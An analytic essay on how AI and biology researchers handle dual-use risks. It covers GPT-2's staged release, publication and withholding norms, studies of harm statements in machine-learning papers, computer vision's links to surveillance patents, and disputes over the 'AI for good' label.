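AI researchers have long treated openness as one of the good things about their field. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge readers. Papers and code were already free online, and the researchers saw no place for paywalled journals in machine learning.

OpenAI chose a name that linked openness with doing good. Its founders said in 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity, would encourage researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a private email that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. In his view "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right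 strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, another founder.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers were annoyed. Some said OpenAI had not shown the model was dangerous and was courting publicity, while others said it had shut out academics who might have studied defences. Critics called the company "ClosedAI". They were holding OpenAI to its own standard of openness, so they pressed it to publish more.

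OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how the model might be misused. A Cornell survey found that people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, which was already public. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had made using about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

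The delay probably prevented little harm, since a determined group could have built the model itself. But it gave researchers nine months to look for problems, and OpenAI could adjust its plans as they reported back. A biology editor can't make such adjustments after publishing a paper in full.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Many of GPT-2's critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws so that companies will fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this reasoning does not automatically apply to AI. Publication helps attackers much less if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot only if a fix exists and they can get it to everyone who is vulnerable.

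A company can often fix a software flaw quickly by writing a patch and sending it to millions of computers. No patch can stop people from believing convincing fake text, and a society may take years to learn to distrust a voice on the telephone. Publishing a method for imitating voices may therefore help fraudsters long before it helps their victims.

The same reasoning weakens Cozzarelli's claim about biology. A paper may be useful both to terrorists and to the people trying to stop them, but terrorists need only one working weapon, while defenders may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare cases, which requires facts about what attackers know and how fast defenders can act. They do not conclude that AI researchers should generally keep their work secret.

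### The protein designers

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of values and commitments, which more than ninety people signed at first and many more signed later. They wrote that the benefits of current AI technologies for protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm", but did not estimate either. This looks like the presumption of benefit, although the field had real achievements, including a Covid vaccine, and the signatories limited their claim to current technology.

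They also accepted some restrictions, promising to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences and to help improve that screening. This is sensible, since a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. It also meant they could leave their publication norms almost unchanged, because the main check would happen at the DNA supplier.

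Microsoft researchers were already examining whether the screening software used by DNA companies worked. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past it. They had told the software's developers in confidence, and most developers had improved their products before the paper came out. The improved software still missed some of the redesigned sequences.

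*Science* published the paper without its most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit body, keeps these and decides who may see them, with levels of access that depend on how sensitive the material is. The American board lacked such a mechanism in 2012, when no agency would take responsibility for sharing the bird flu details. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in 2026, recommends similar arrangements for other high-risk data, with records of who has used the data.

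Authors have to agree to such a scheme, however, and they can avoid journals altogether by posting papers on preprint servers, which don't require peer review. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* reports an analysis that found only 68% of these servers did any screening before making a paper public.

### Withholding for safety and withholding for profit

An AI company that keeps a method secret also keeps it from competitors, while a journal gains nothing commercially by withholding part of a paper. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Almost anyone could pay to use GPT-4, so the secrecy did little to stop customers misusing it. It could have slowed other groups trying to build similar models, which would also have helped OpenAI's business.

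A company's behavior makes it easier to tell whether it is withholding material for safety or for profit. If the motive is safety, the company should be willing to lose sales, show the material to independent experts, and say what would have to change before it released more. A company protecting its profits has no reason to do any of these things, and will keep back whatever would help its rivals, dangerous or not. OpenAI did reasonably well by this standard with GPT-2 and badly with GPT-4.

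Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is closer to the GPT-2 case. The model was exceptionally good at finding software security flaws, and Anthropic decided not to put it on general sale. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some forty others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so that it can later prove what it had found and when. Szilard's plan for fission papers would have let physicists do the same.

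Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, and it gave access to several companies, including a direct competitor. But a company also gains publicity by announcing that its product is too powerful to sell, and large customers got an early look at the model. Anthropic also chose who received protection first, and smaller firms and foreign governments had no obvious right to be included.

Three months later, Anthropic chose to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. According to PostQuantum.com, its designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

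Under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, this is an easy case. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers had nothing to break into, and defenders only had to avoid adopting it. The unrepaired flaws in widely used software were the opposite, because attackers could have exploited them at once. Anthropic treated the two differently, as a developer concerned about safety would. Doing so also suited its commercial interests, though, because the HAWK result was an impressive advertisement for a model that most people could not buy.

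### What moved each field

Biology journals acted on misuse under outside pressure. The anthrax letters and the fear of new laws led to the 2003 statement, and government concern did much to turn the bird flu papers into a public dispute. Once the pressure eased, editors went back to publishing nearly everything. The main exception is mirror life, where the scientists had relatively little to lose.

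AI developers have been more likely than biologists to restrict their work before anything went wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 without an attack or a law to prompt it, and its 2018 charter had already predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. A company that describes itself as protecting humanity can justify secrecy as part of that mission, whereas biologists had to defend secrecy against a long tradition of treating open publication as a public service. Secrecy also put less at risk for AI companies, and after 2019 they increasingly stood to gain from it.

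Researchers' belief that their field does good can lead them towards openness or secrecy, depending on what they think the good consists of. PNAS published the milk paper because its editors believed that open science protects people, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that a delay would protect them. Both could describe their decision as responsible, and both could make it without anyone else's permission.

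## What do AI papers say about harmful uses of the work?

Influential AI papers almost never mentioned that the work could cause harm until a leading conference required it. Most did not mention any benefit to society either, even though AI experts are much more optimistic about the technology than the public is. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that the papers mostly discussed how well their methods worked.

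### The values in 100 influential papers

Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two prestigious machine-learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting every quality its authors presented as desirable. They started with a few ethical principles from earlier work and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its research to a need in society and how fully it discussed possible harm.

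The researchers found 59 values in more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 papers. Authors praised performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only one paper discussed possible harm, and one other mentioned it in passing. The 98 that didn't mention harm included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. Pairs of readers independently graded 40% of the papers and largely agreed about which discussed harm (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

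The authors also said fairly little about the good their work might do. In 68 papers they mentioned no social need, and in 17 they named one without explaining how the research would help. They made a rigorous case in only four. This fits poorly with the idea that researchers overlook misuse because they see their work as benevolent, since most of these authors didn't present it that way. Still, they mentioned a social need in 32 papers and harm in only two, and they usually gave little support for the benefit, as one would expect if they presumed their work did good.

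Birhane and colleagues blame a different belief, that machine learning is neutral. They argue that this belief protects the field from criticism and lets researchers emphasise benefits without asking who receives them. A researcher who thinks her work is neutral can ignore misuse without having an opinion on whether her field does good.

Career incentives could also explain most of why papers so rarely mention harm. Authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers from their own field, many of whom want to see a method beat the previous best result. Corporate employment is a weaker explanation, because authors hardly ever mentioned harm in 2008–09 either, when 24% of papers had at least one author from a company, compared with 55% in 2018–19.

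*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to look for values in many more papers. It proposes checking next whether the values vary with funding and seniority, which would help test the explanations based on money and careers. But it covers only abstracts, where authors have little room to discuss misuse. Birhane and colleagues also found that automated methods missed subtly expressed values.

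### What authors wrote when NeurIPS required it

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a broader impact statement on the possible social consequences of their work. The instructions asked for "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, so authors could no longer cite lack of space. If their work was theoretical, they could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

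The organisers were less clear about what would happen to a paper with a poor statement. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that they might reject one on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the rest had statements of about 100 words. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. They found that respondents were nonchalant about the requirement and saw it as a burden, and that most had spent less than two hours on the statement.

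*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) covers 300 statements, taken in random order from the 1,899 accepted papers. Coding stopped there because new statements were adding little. Nanayakkara did the coding and regularly discussed it with the other two, so the counts depend more on one person's judgement than those of Birhane and colleagues do.

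The most common theme they counted was efficiency, which appeared in 90 of the 300 statements. Bias or fairness appeared in 72, robustness and reliability in 64, privacy in 58, employment in 19, and the media, mainly misinformation, in 18. These counts include benefits as well as harms. For example, some authors who wrote about privacy expected their work to protect personal data, while others feared it would help with surveillance. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count positive and negative consequences separately, so their figures can't show how far authors favoured the benefits.

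Some authors discussed good and bad consequences at length, while others spent nearly the whole statement on benefits and added a short caveat at the end. One paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, ended by conceding that people might apply any such method to military activities. Other authors listed only benefits or denied any harm, including one team that wrote "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

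In 27 statements, authors suggested that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, authors also described their work as theoretical but discussed its possible consequences.

When authors did write about misuse, some attributed it to malicious actors, such as people who might use a text generator to spread fake news or impersonate someone. This fits the tendency to blame outsiders. Others recognised that an ordinary customer could cause harm. One team wrote that social media companies could use its method, which would disadvantage people who worry about being analysed or targeted.

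Benjamin Biggs and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct human bodies in three dimensions from images. They argued that their work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on technology that anyone could already get. British biologists had made a similar argument, that somebody else would do a dangerous experiment anyway. Biggs and colleagues may have been right about their own paper, but if every team in a field improves a method slightly and says the same, the method can become far more dangerous without anyone being responsible.

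### Naming a risk and doing something about it

Far fewer authors suggested what to do about the problems they raised. In 62 of the 300 statements, they recommended ways to make AI safer or more effective in use, such as checking a model's assumptions, keeping people involved in decisions or developing ways to detect misuse. Of the 58 who raised privacy, 16 recommended protecting it. Some of the other 42 had presented their work as good for privacy, so they had less reason to recommend anything.

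Authors said who should act in 72 statements. They often named practitioners, companies or policymakers, though some named other researchers and a few promised to do something themselves. In another 22, they made recommendations without saying who should carry them out. We would expect this pattern from the division of labour, but recommending a deepfake detector does not protect anyone until somebody builds one.

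The rule explains part of this gap. The organisers asked authors to describe consequences but not remedies, and announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced. By then authors could still add a warning or hold back their code, but they could hardly choose a different project. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that authors start drafting such statements early, while they can still change their plans.

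They also use Douglas's distinction between negligence and recklessness. A statement might reduce negligence by making authors look for risks, and reduce recklessness by making them suggest how to address those risks. If authors only identify risks, the statement could replace negligence with recklessness, because a researcher who writes down an unreasonable risk and then carries on as before is taking that risk knowingly.

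In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses potential negative effects on society. The question still prompts authors to consider harm, but they can answer it without writing anything about harm.

### From computer vision to surveillance patents

Several of the researchers who studied values in machine learning then tried a method that depends less on what authors say about harm. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; later version in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced what happened to research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the field's most influential conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

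Six members of the team closely read 100 papers from 2010 onwards, each paired with a patent that cited it. They recorded the most personal kind of data that each document was designed to analyse.

| Most personal data analysed | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
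| Other information about people | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows together cover the 90% of papers and 86% of patents that Kalluri and colleagues describe as extracting data about humans. They also looked for designs that guaranteed people control over their own personal data, and found none.

Their definition of human data is very broad. One paper qualified because it showed how to divide a scene into objects and used a picture of an office as its example. Another described a way to search for clothing by sketching it. Few people would call either method surveillance, although someone could adapt it for that purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to surveil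 individuals or groups, and noted that these often have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

Even counting only faces, bodies and body parts, 71% of the papers analysed people. But Kalluri and colleagues chose only papers cited in patents. Research on people may be easier to sell than research on other subjects, so the share across the whole field could be lower.

### What the patent figures show

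For the full collection, the team searched patents by computer for words that suggested surveillance. They counted a paper as used in surveillance if at least one patent citing it contained such a word. By this measure, 50% of the 1990s papers with citing patents contributed to surveillance, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. In their first draft, Kalluri and colleagues gave the underlying numbers as 335 papers in the 1990s and more than 1,800 in the 2010s, which is the fivefold increase that the press reported.

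Much of the increase came from growth in patenting. The number of papers cited by at least one patent rose from 664 to 2,327, so the number of surveillance papers would have grown about three and a half times even if their share had stayed at one half. The rise in the share is therefore better evidence that the field's direction changed than the rise in the number.

The search words also inflate the figures. They include "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "security" and "recommend". A simple search for "hand" would pick up a patent containing "on the other hand". Kalluri and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by reading ten random patents for each word and dropping unreliable words, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But ten patents are too few to measure a word's error rate precisely.

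A paper also counts as contributing to surveillance if just one patent that cites it contains one of the words. About half of the citing patents did (more than 11,000 out of 23,000), but 79% of the papers from the 2010s counted. A useful general method cited by fifty patents has fifty chances to count, even if forty-nine of those patents have nothing to do with surveillance.

A manual check found that over 99% of the database's links between papers and patents were correct, but that it had missed about a fifth of the true links. Inventors cite papers for many reasons, including to credit a method they built on directly, to give background, or to show how their invention differs. Many patents never become products, and some surveillance systems never appear in a patent. A citation shows that someone connected an invention with the research, but not that the invention depended on the research,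 that anyone used the invention on the public, or that the researchers expected either.

Kalluri and colleagues argue that their findings do not depend on unforeseen misuse by "bad actors", because they studied uses that authors and inventors described themselves. This is convincing for the papers they read closely, whose authors often presented the analysis of faces or bodies as a strength. One paper listed monitoring people in public areas and checking their identity among its applications. The argument is less convincing for the thousands of other papers, because the team searched only the patents for those.

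Researchers who advertise surveillance as a use of their work have not overlooked it. They may regard it as a service to public safety, and so not as misuse. Many of these papers do not discuss the people being watched, who might disagree.

The study also makes it harder to blame surveillance on a few unscrupulous laboratories. Among institutions and countries with at least ten cited papers, 74% of institutions and 83% of countries had a majority of those papers contribute to surveillance patents. We would expect a majority at most institutions, since about 71% of all the cited papers contributed to such patents. According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT produced the most such papers. These institutions are central to the field, so a computer-vision researcher who worries only about rogue outsiders is probably overlooking much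 of the research that contributes to surveillance.

Research with an obviously good purpose can still end up helping the police. Luca Soldaini, who co-wrote the study, gave the example of self-driving cars in an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but its cameras also record people who never agreed to it, and police have requested such footage as evidence. An engineer working on collision avoidance could be right that her work saves lives and never think about who might ask for the recordings.

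### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues also object to the way computer-vision researchers write about people. One paper in their sample explicitly used "objects" to mean both the things people handle and parts of the human body. Another described a better way to classify objects and did not mention people in its text, but the categories in tiny print in its first figure included "person", "people" and "person sitting".

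A researcher who calls people "objects" isn't necessarily hiding anything, because "object" is a standard technical term. Computer scientists call finding anything in an image "object detection", whether the thing is a bicycle, a dog or a child, and a method that finds all three needs a general name. Patent applicants have a further reason to prefer the term, since a claim about detecting objects covers more than a claim about detecting pedestrians.

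Kalluri told 404 Media that patent lawyers had described a deliberate effort to establish in law that "object" could include a human. Her co-author Myra Cheng argued that using the word for people makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for them, especially for those who are already marginalised.

Both sides may be right. Each researcher can use the word "object" innocently, and the field can still become harder for outsiders to understand. A journalist or an ethics committee looking for research on people would easily miss a paper that mentions them only in the labels of a figure. A simple experiment could test whether the word also affects researchers' own attention to misuse. An experimenter could describe the same method to two groups of students, as detecting objects to one and as detecting people to the other, and ask both how someone might misuse it.

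The claim that authors increasingly hide surveillance is weaker. Birhane said in the university's announcement that the field's language had "increasingly adapted" to obscure it. But the preprint supports this with examples and doesn't count how often authors used such language in each decade. The team's analysis of titles is partly evidence against the claim, because words such as "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "person" and "action" of the 2010s. This suggests that authors had become more open about studying people, even if they still said little about the harm it might do.

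### Why silence is hard to interpret

Authors who don't mention misuse in a paper may still have thought about it. Conference papers have strict page limits, and a paragraph on misuse takes the place of an experiment that might persuade a reviewer. They may also think the danger is too obvious to mention, or worry that a warning will attract bad publicity. Some employers check papers before publication and would prefer that authors leave the subject out.

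The NeurIPS rule gives some support to this view. Once authors had extra space and an instruction to consider harm, many described how people might misuse their work. The comparison with earlier work is rough, because Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers and Nanayakkara and colleagues took a random sample from a single year. Still, the difference is far too large to come from sampling alone, which suggests that earlier authors could often see harmful uses but had no reason to write about them.

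However, some researchers may have first considered misuse when they wrote their broader impact statement. The drug designers likewise did so only after a conference invitation prompted them. It is hard to tell from a broader impact statement how long its author has worried about misuse.

A mention of misuse can therefore be as hard to interpret as its absence. An author can meet the requirement with little thought by copying a sentence about malicious actors from a colleague's paper, and someone who wrote nothing may have quietly dropped a more dangerous project. Researchers could learn more by asking authors privately when they first considered misuse and whether they changed anything as a result, then comparing the answers with what they published.

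## What does the label "AI for good" draw attention to?

The label "AI for good" draws attention to problems that AI might help solve, such as disease and hunger, and away from disputes over what counts as good and who decides. Most influential machine-learning papers don't mention a social need, but a project with this label almost has to.

### Where the label came from and what it covers

Computer scientists were using similar phrases before the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. A leading data-mining conference took "Data Mining for Social Good" as its theme in 2014, and Bloomberg began an annual Data for Good Exchange that year, according to Ben Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018). Google launched its AI for Social Good programme in 2018, with projects such as flood forecasting. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research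 group critical of the industry, cites a count of 214 "responsible AI" initiatives and groups Google's and Microsoft's programmes with those of governments, charities and universities.

The ITU's summit covers a similarly wide range. UN Geneva (2024) reports that 47 UN agencies presented more than 400 projects there, in fields including climate, health, education and disaster response. Many projects refer to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members adopted in 2015.

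*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the number of "AI for social good" projects rose from 170 in 2018 to over 600 in 2023, and that 72% never left research and development. Of the 112 papers on AI agents for social good reviewed in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026), only 28 reported any use or small test in the real world. Plenty of other research never reaches users either, but a system meant to help people does them no good, and can't do them much harm, until somebody uses it.

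How people choose and judge projects may contribute to this. Slides by Frederic Werner of the ITU describe one of the ITU's competitions, held in 2023, on the energy consumption of 5G networks. Entrants worked with data from 200 base stations, competed on a live leaderboard, and submitted a report and code. A leaderboard can show whose model predicts energy use best, but not whether any phone company later used less energy.

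*Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* (2025) scores proposals under three headings: appropriateness, thoroughness and expected effectiveness. None of them concerns misuse. Assessors rate effectiveness on the assumption that the project succeeds, so a proposal can score well with little evidence that anyone will adopt it. *Impact Matters!* (2026) criticizes many initiatives for being vague about what serving "the good" means, and proposes auditing the effects of individual projects.

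### Who decides what is good

Green argues that data scientists have no working definition of "social good" and rely on rough assumptions such as "crime is bad". As a result, the same label covers work to hold police accountable and work to help police investigate crime. People who disagree about policing would not call both good. Green worries that powerful groups can then present their own view of what is good as a neutral fact.

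Green's main example is a project on "adversarial groups" at a centre for AI and society at the University of Southern California. The centre introduced the project by mentioning extremists such as ISIS, but the project's only publication was about classifying crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related. The researchers used the police department's gang data, which Green calls notoriously biased. Many people in the affected neighbourhoods would consider such a tool seriously harmful. The police would also be using it as intended, so this would not count as misuse if the word means a use the field disowns.

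It is less clear that the label caused the problem. When critics challenged the gang paper, a senior author replied, "It's basic research." He was appealing to neutrality rather than to doing good, and could have said the same about a project with any name. Green thinks the vagueness comes from failing to see that others might disagree, not from trying to stifle debate. He also names an exception, the research group Mechanism Design for Social Good, which states that it aims to improve opportunities for people who have historically had few.

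Nemkova and colleagues provide some evidence for Green's view. Papers on health or the environment named a place or population 37–40% of the time, counting broad terms such as "global". Papers on institutions and social policy did so only 13% of the time, although laws and politics differ more between countries than symptoms such as swollen legs do. However, the team classified papers from their titles and abstracts, mostly with the help of language models, so some papers may discuss a particular country in the main text.

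Green also objects that data scientists compare their tools with the status quo rather than with other reforms. Many American courts require defendants to pay bail to stay out of jail before trial. Data scientists proposed replacing this with algorithms that predict who will reoffend or fail to appear, while other reformers wanted to end pretrial detention. An algorithm can look like progress compared with cash bail but make abolition less likely by making detention seem more scientific. Readers who don't share Green's preference for abolition can still accept his point that technical fixes should be compared with non-technical ones. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed the algorithms, withdrew its support in 2020.

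### Chatbots for refugees

In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Mirca Madianou (2021) looked for harm in projects whose purpose few people would dispute. She interviewed 45 people involved in humanitarian technology, attended 12 industry events and hackathons, and tried chatbots that aid agencies had made for refugees.

The World Food Programme tested one of these chatbots in two Kenyan refugee camps. When Madianou used it in December 2020, it gave 27 May as the date of the next monthly food payment. When she asked why the two camps received different amounts, it replied that it did not understand. In one of the camps, fewer than a fifth of households had a phone. An earlier version ran on Facebook Messenger, but the agency had no formal agreement with Facebook and so had no control over what happened to refugees' data.

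X2AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, launched a psychotherapy chatbot called Karim for Syrians in Lebanon and reportedly tried it on 60 people. The company's American chatbot supplemented human therapists, but Karim's users had no therapists. The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* covered X2AI. One aid worker told Madianou that such projects were "essentially advertising for companies".

Madianou documented wrong answers, poor access and weak control over data. She argues that these problems could lead to worse harm, such as a refugee spending hours and scarce money travelling to the wrong meeting point. Her seven groups of interviewees included donors, developers and aid workers but not refugees, though she also draws on her earlier research with typhoon survivors in the Philippines. The chatbots were far cruder than today's. A modern one would probably have understood her question, but it could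 still give an out-of-date answer, and better conversation does not settle who controls the data.

The agencies were aware of these problems. The UN refugee agency tested a chatbot in Jordan with Facebook's help in 2017 and 2018, found legal and data-protection problems, and withdrew it.

### What the label's defenders can point to

Defenders of the label can point to work that is hard to object to. In her keynote to the 2026 summit, *Together for AI for Good*, ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026) described a pregnant woman asking a chatbot about swollen legs. In English, the chatbot would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year, but in Kiswahili it might tell her not to worry. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a Kiswahili speech-recognition system that runs offline on cheap devices, and won a competition that the ITU helped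 to run. Bogdan-Martin did not say whether any clinic uses the system. Still, commercial developers have less reason to work on a language whose speakers have little money, and a prize may well draw engineers to it.

Defenders have also tried to say what "good" means. In 2020 Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues defined AI for social good as work that reduces harm to people or nature, or that enables "socially preferable" developments. This definition partly answers Green's complaint, though people will disagree about what is preferable. They also listed seven factors for designers to consider, including introducing a system in small steps, getting consent to use personal data, and fitting the system to the people who will receive it.

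A designer who followed this advice would have avoided several of the faults Madianou found. But the advice doesn't answer Madianou's objection to companies trying out unproven products on refugees at all, since Karim's trial on 60 people was already a small step. The factor closest to misuse concerns people who game the data a system relies on, and it offers little help with a customer who buys a system and uses it for another purpose.

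The label may also attract people who go on to ask harder questions. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good*, held in December 2019, listed the unintended harms of deployed systems among the problems they wanted to address. Green presented *"Good" isn't good enough* there. The description of a panel, NeurIPS's *Towards a Social Good?*, included the question of who defines social good and an invitation to dissent. The panellists were to discuss how they resist dangerous research, particularly in surveillance and criminal justice.

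Green reports that when two panellists at the workshop described AI's harm to communities of colour, several computer scientists replied that nobody can foresee the effects of research or stop others from misusing it. The workshop is evidence that critics could be heard under the label, but not that the label made anyone critical, since Green had already been making his argument for at least a year.

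### Do good projects shield other work from scrutiny?

Ethics washing originally meant using the language of ethics to fend off regulation. Critics now also accuse companies of ethics washing when they use good projects to distract from harm they do elsewhere. *The Perils of 'Tech for Good' Lie in its Politics of Helping*, a commentary on technology companies' humanitarian work, argues that the companies do this work partly to make up for unjust business practices.

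The most direct evidence of a company's motive would be internal documents, such as a plan to publicise a flood-forecasting tool in the week that news of a surveillance contract was due. But even a sincere project could reduce scrutiny, and a cynical one might not, so the effect has to be measured separately. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of journalists or officials about a company's good projects, then see whether that half asks fewer questions about its other contracts than the rest do.

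None of the critics discussed so far offers evidence of either kind. Madianou shows that a good project can bring a company publicity, but not that the publicity protects it. The closest experimental evidence is that people who read only about a technology's benefits see less risk in that same technology. That research did not test whether praise for a company's flood forecasts would make people less worried about its military work.

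### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and has studied how harm is discussed in AI papers, made the charge of ethics washing at the AI for Good summit itself. The ITU had invited her to give a keynote on 8 July 2025, which she titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) had already called the consensus that AI should benefit humanity "vacuous" unless somebody works out who gains and who loses.

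In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) writes that she sent an abstract more than a month before her talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, ITU representatives and summit organisers told her she must change the slides substantially or hold an informal conversation on stage without slides. Over the next hour, she removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also dropped a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data.

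Birhane told Sara Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single out those five. When she declined, they told her to withdraw, then relented about ten minutes later. She suspects they were worried about publicity, because another speaker had just suggested that she talk to the *New York Times*.

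The ITU replied that speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society". Coda Story, which published the reply, noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane said that nobody had apologised. Almost every detail of the negotiation comes from her, but the ITU's reply does not contradict her account.

The offer about the logos suggests that the organisers could tolerate a slide about AI and war crimes as long as it did not identify particular companies. In a Bluesky post that Goudarzi quotes, Birhane wrote that in the end she had to either remove the logos and "everything that names names (big tech particularly)" or cancel the talk. This fits the tendency to discuss misuse in general terms while avoiding mention of a field's own employers and funders.

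However, the label may not explain the organisers' behaviour. A UN agency answers to its member states and might want to keep accusations against Israel out of any event it runs, and the organisers of an ordinary trade fair might also avoid embarrassing large companies. The ITU also had not excluded critics from the start, since one of its press notices had listed Birhane as a featured speaker, along with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a prominent critic of large technology companies.

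Birhane's stronger evidence of corporate influence is her count of main-stage speakers. Of the 82, 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The ITU programme included a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, about his company's "bold embrace of AI". A programme like this would give companies many chances to describe their good work and leave few people on stage to ask about their other work.

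The dispute reached the press within two days, so if the organisers hoped to keep the companies' names out of the discussion, they failed. According to the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane later gave the full talk at MozFest, a festival run by Mozilla. She also used the summit's name to criticise it, telling Goudarzi that the event was supposed to be "all about doing good" and that companies could not claim to serve the UN's goal of peace and justice while supplying technology for war. Staff at Google DeepMind have used the same phrase to criticise their employer.

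A year later, Bogdan-Martin spoke openly in her keynote about risks, including AI's growing use of electricity, lost jobs, and agents that people might be unable to control. She did not mention war or surveillance, or blame any company or government. That month she, Benioff and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched an AI for Good Global Commission. According to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, the commission's founding members include the chief executives of Accenture, Qualcomm and Vodafone.

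In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts welcomed the AI for Good initiative but protested that civil society and universities appeared to lack meaningful representation. They reminded the ITU that it had spent two decades defending the principle that governments and companies should not run the internet by themselves.

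## Why do some researchers refuse defence work while others accept it?

American researchers who refused defence work have usually objected to a particular war or weapon rather than to weapons research as such. Many who accept defence work believe just as firmly that they are doing good, because they expect a strong military to prevent war. Others want the money, or see their project as basic research that has little to do with fighting.

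### The research stoppage at MIT

In the late 1960s, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could hardly avoid military money. In 1967, defence agencies paid for more than a third of the research on MIT's main campus and 98% of the work at its Lincoln Laboratory, according to figures from the historian Sarah Bridger that Wolfe (2015) repeats in *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*, a review of Bridger's book.

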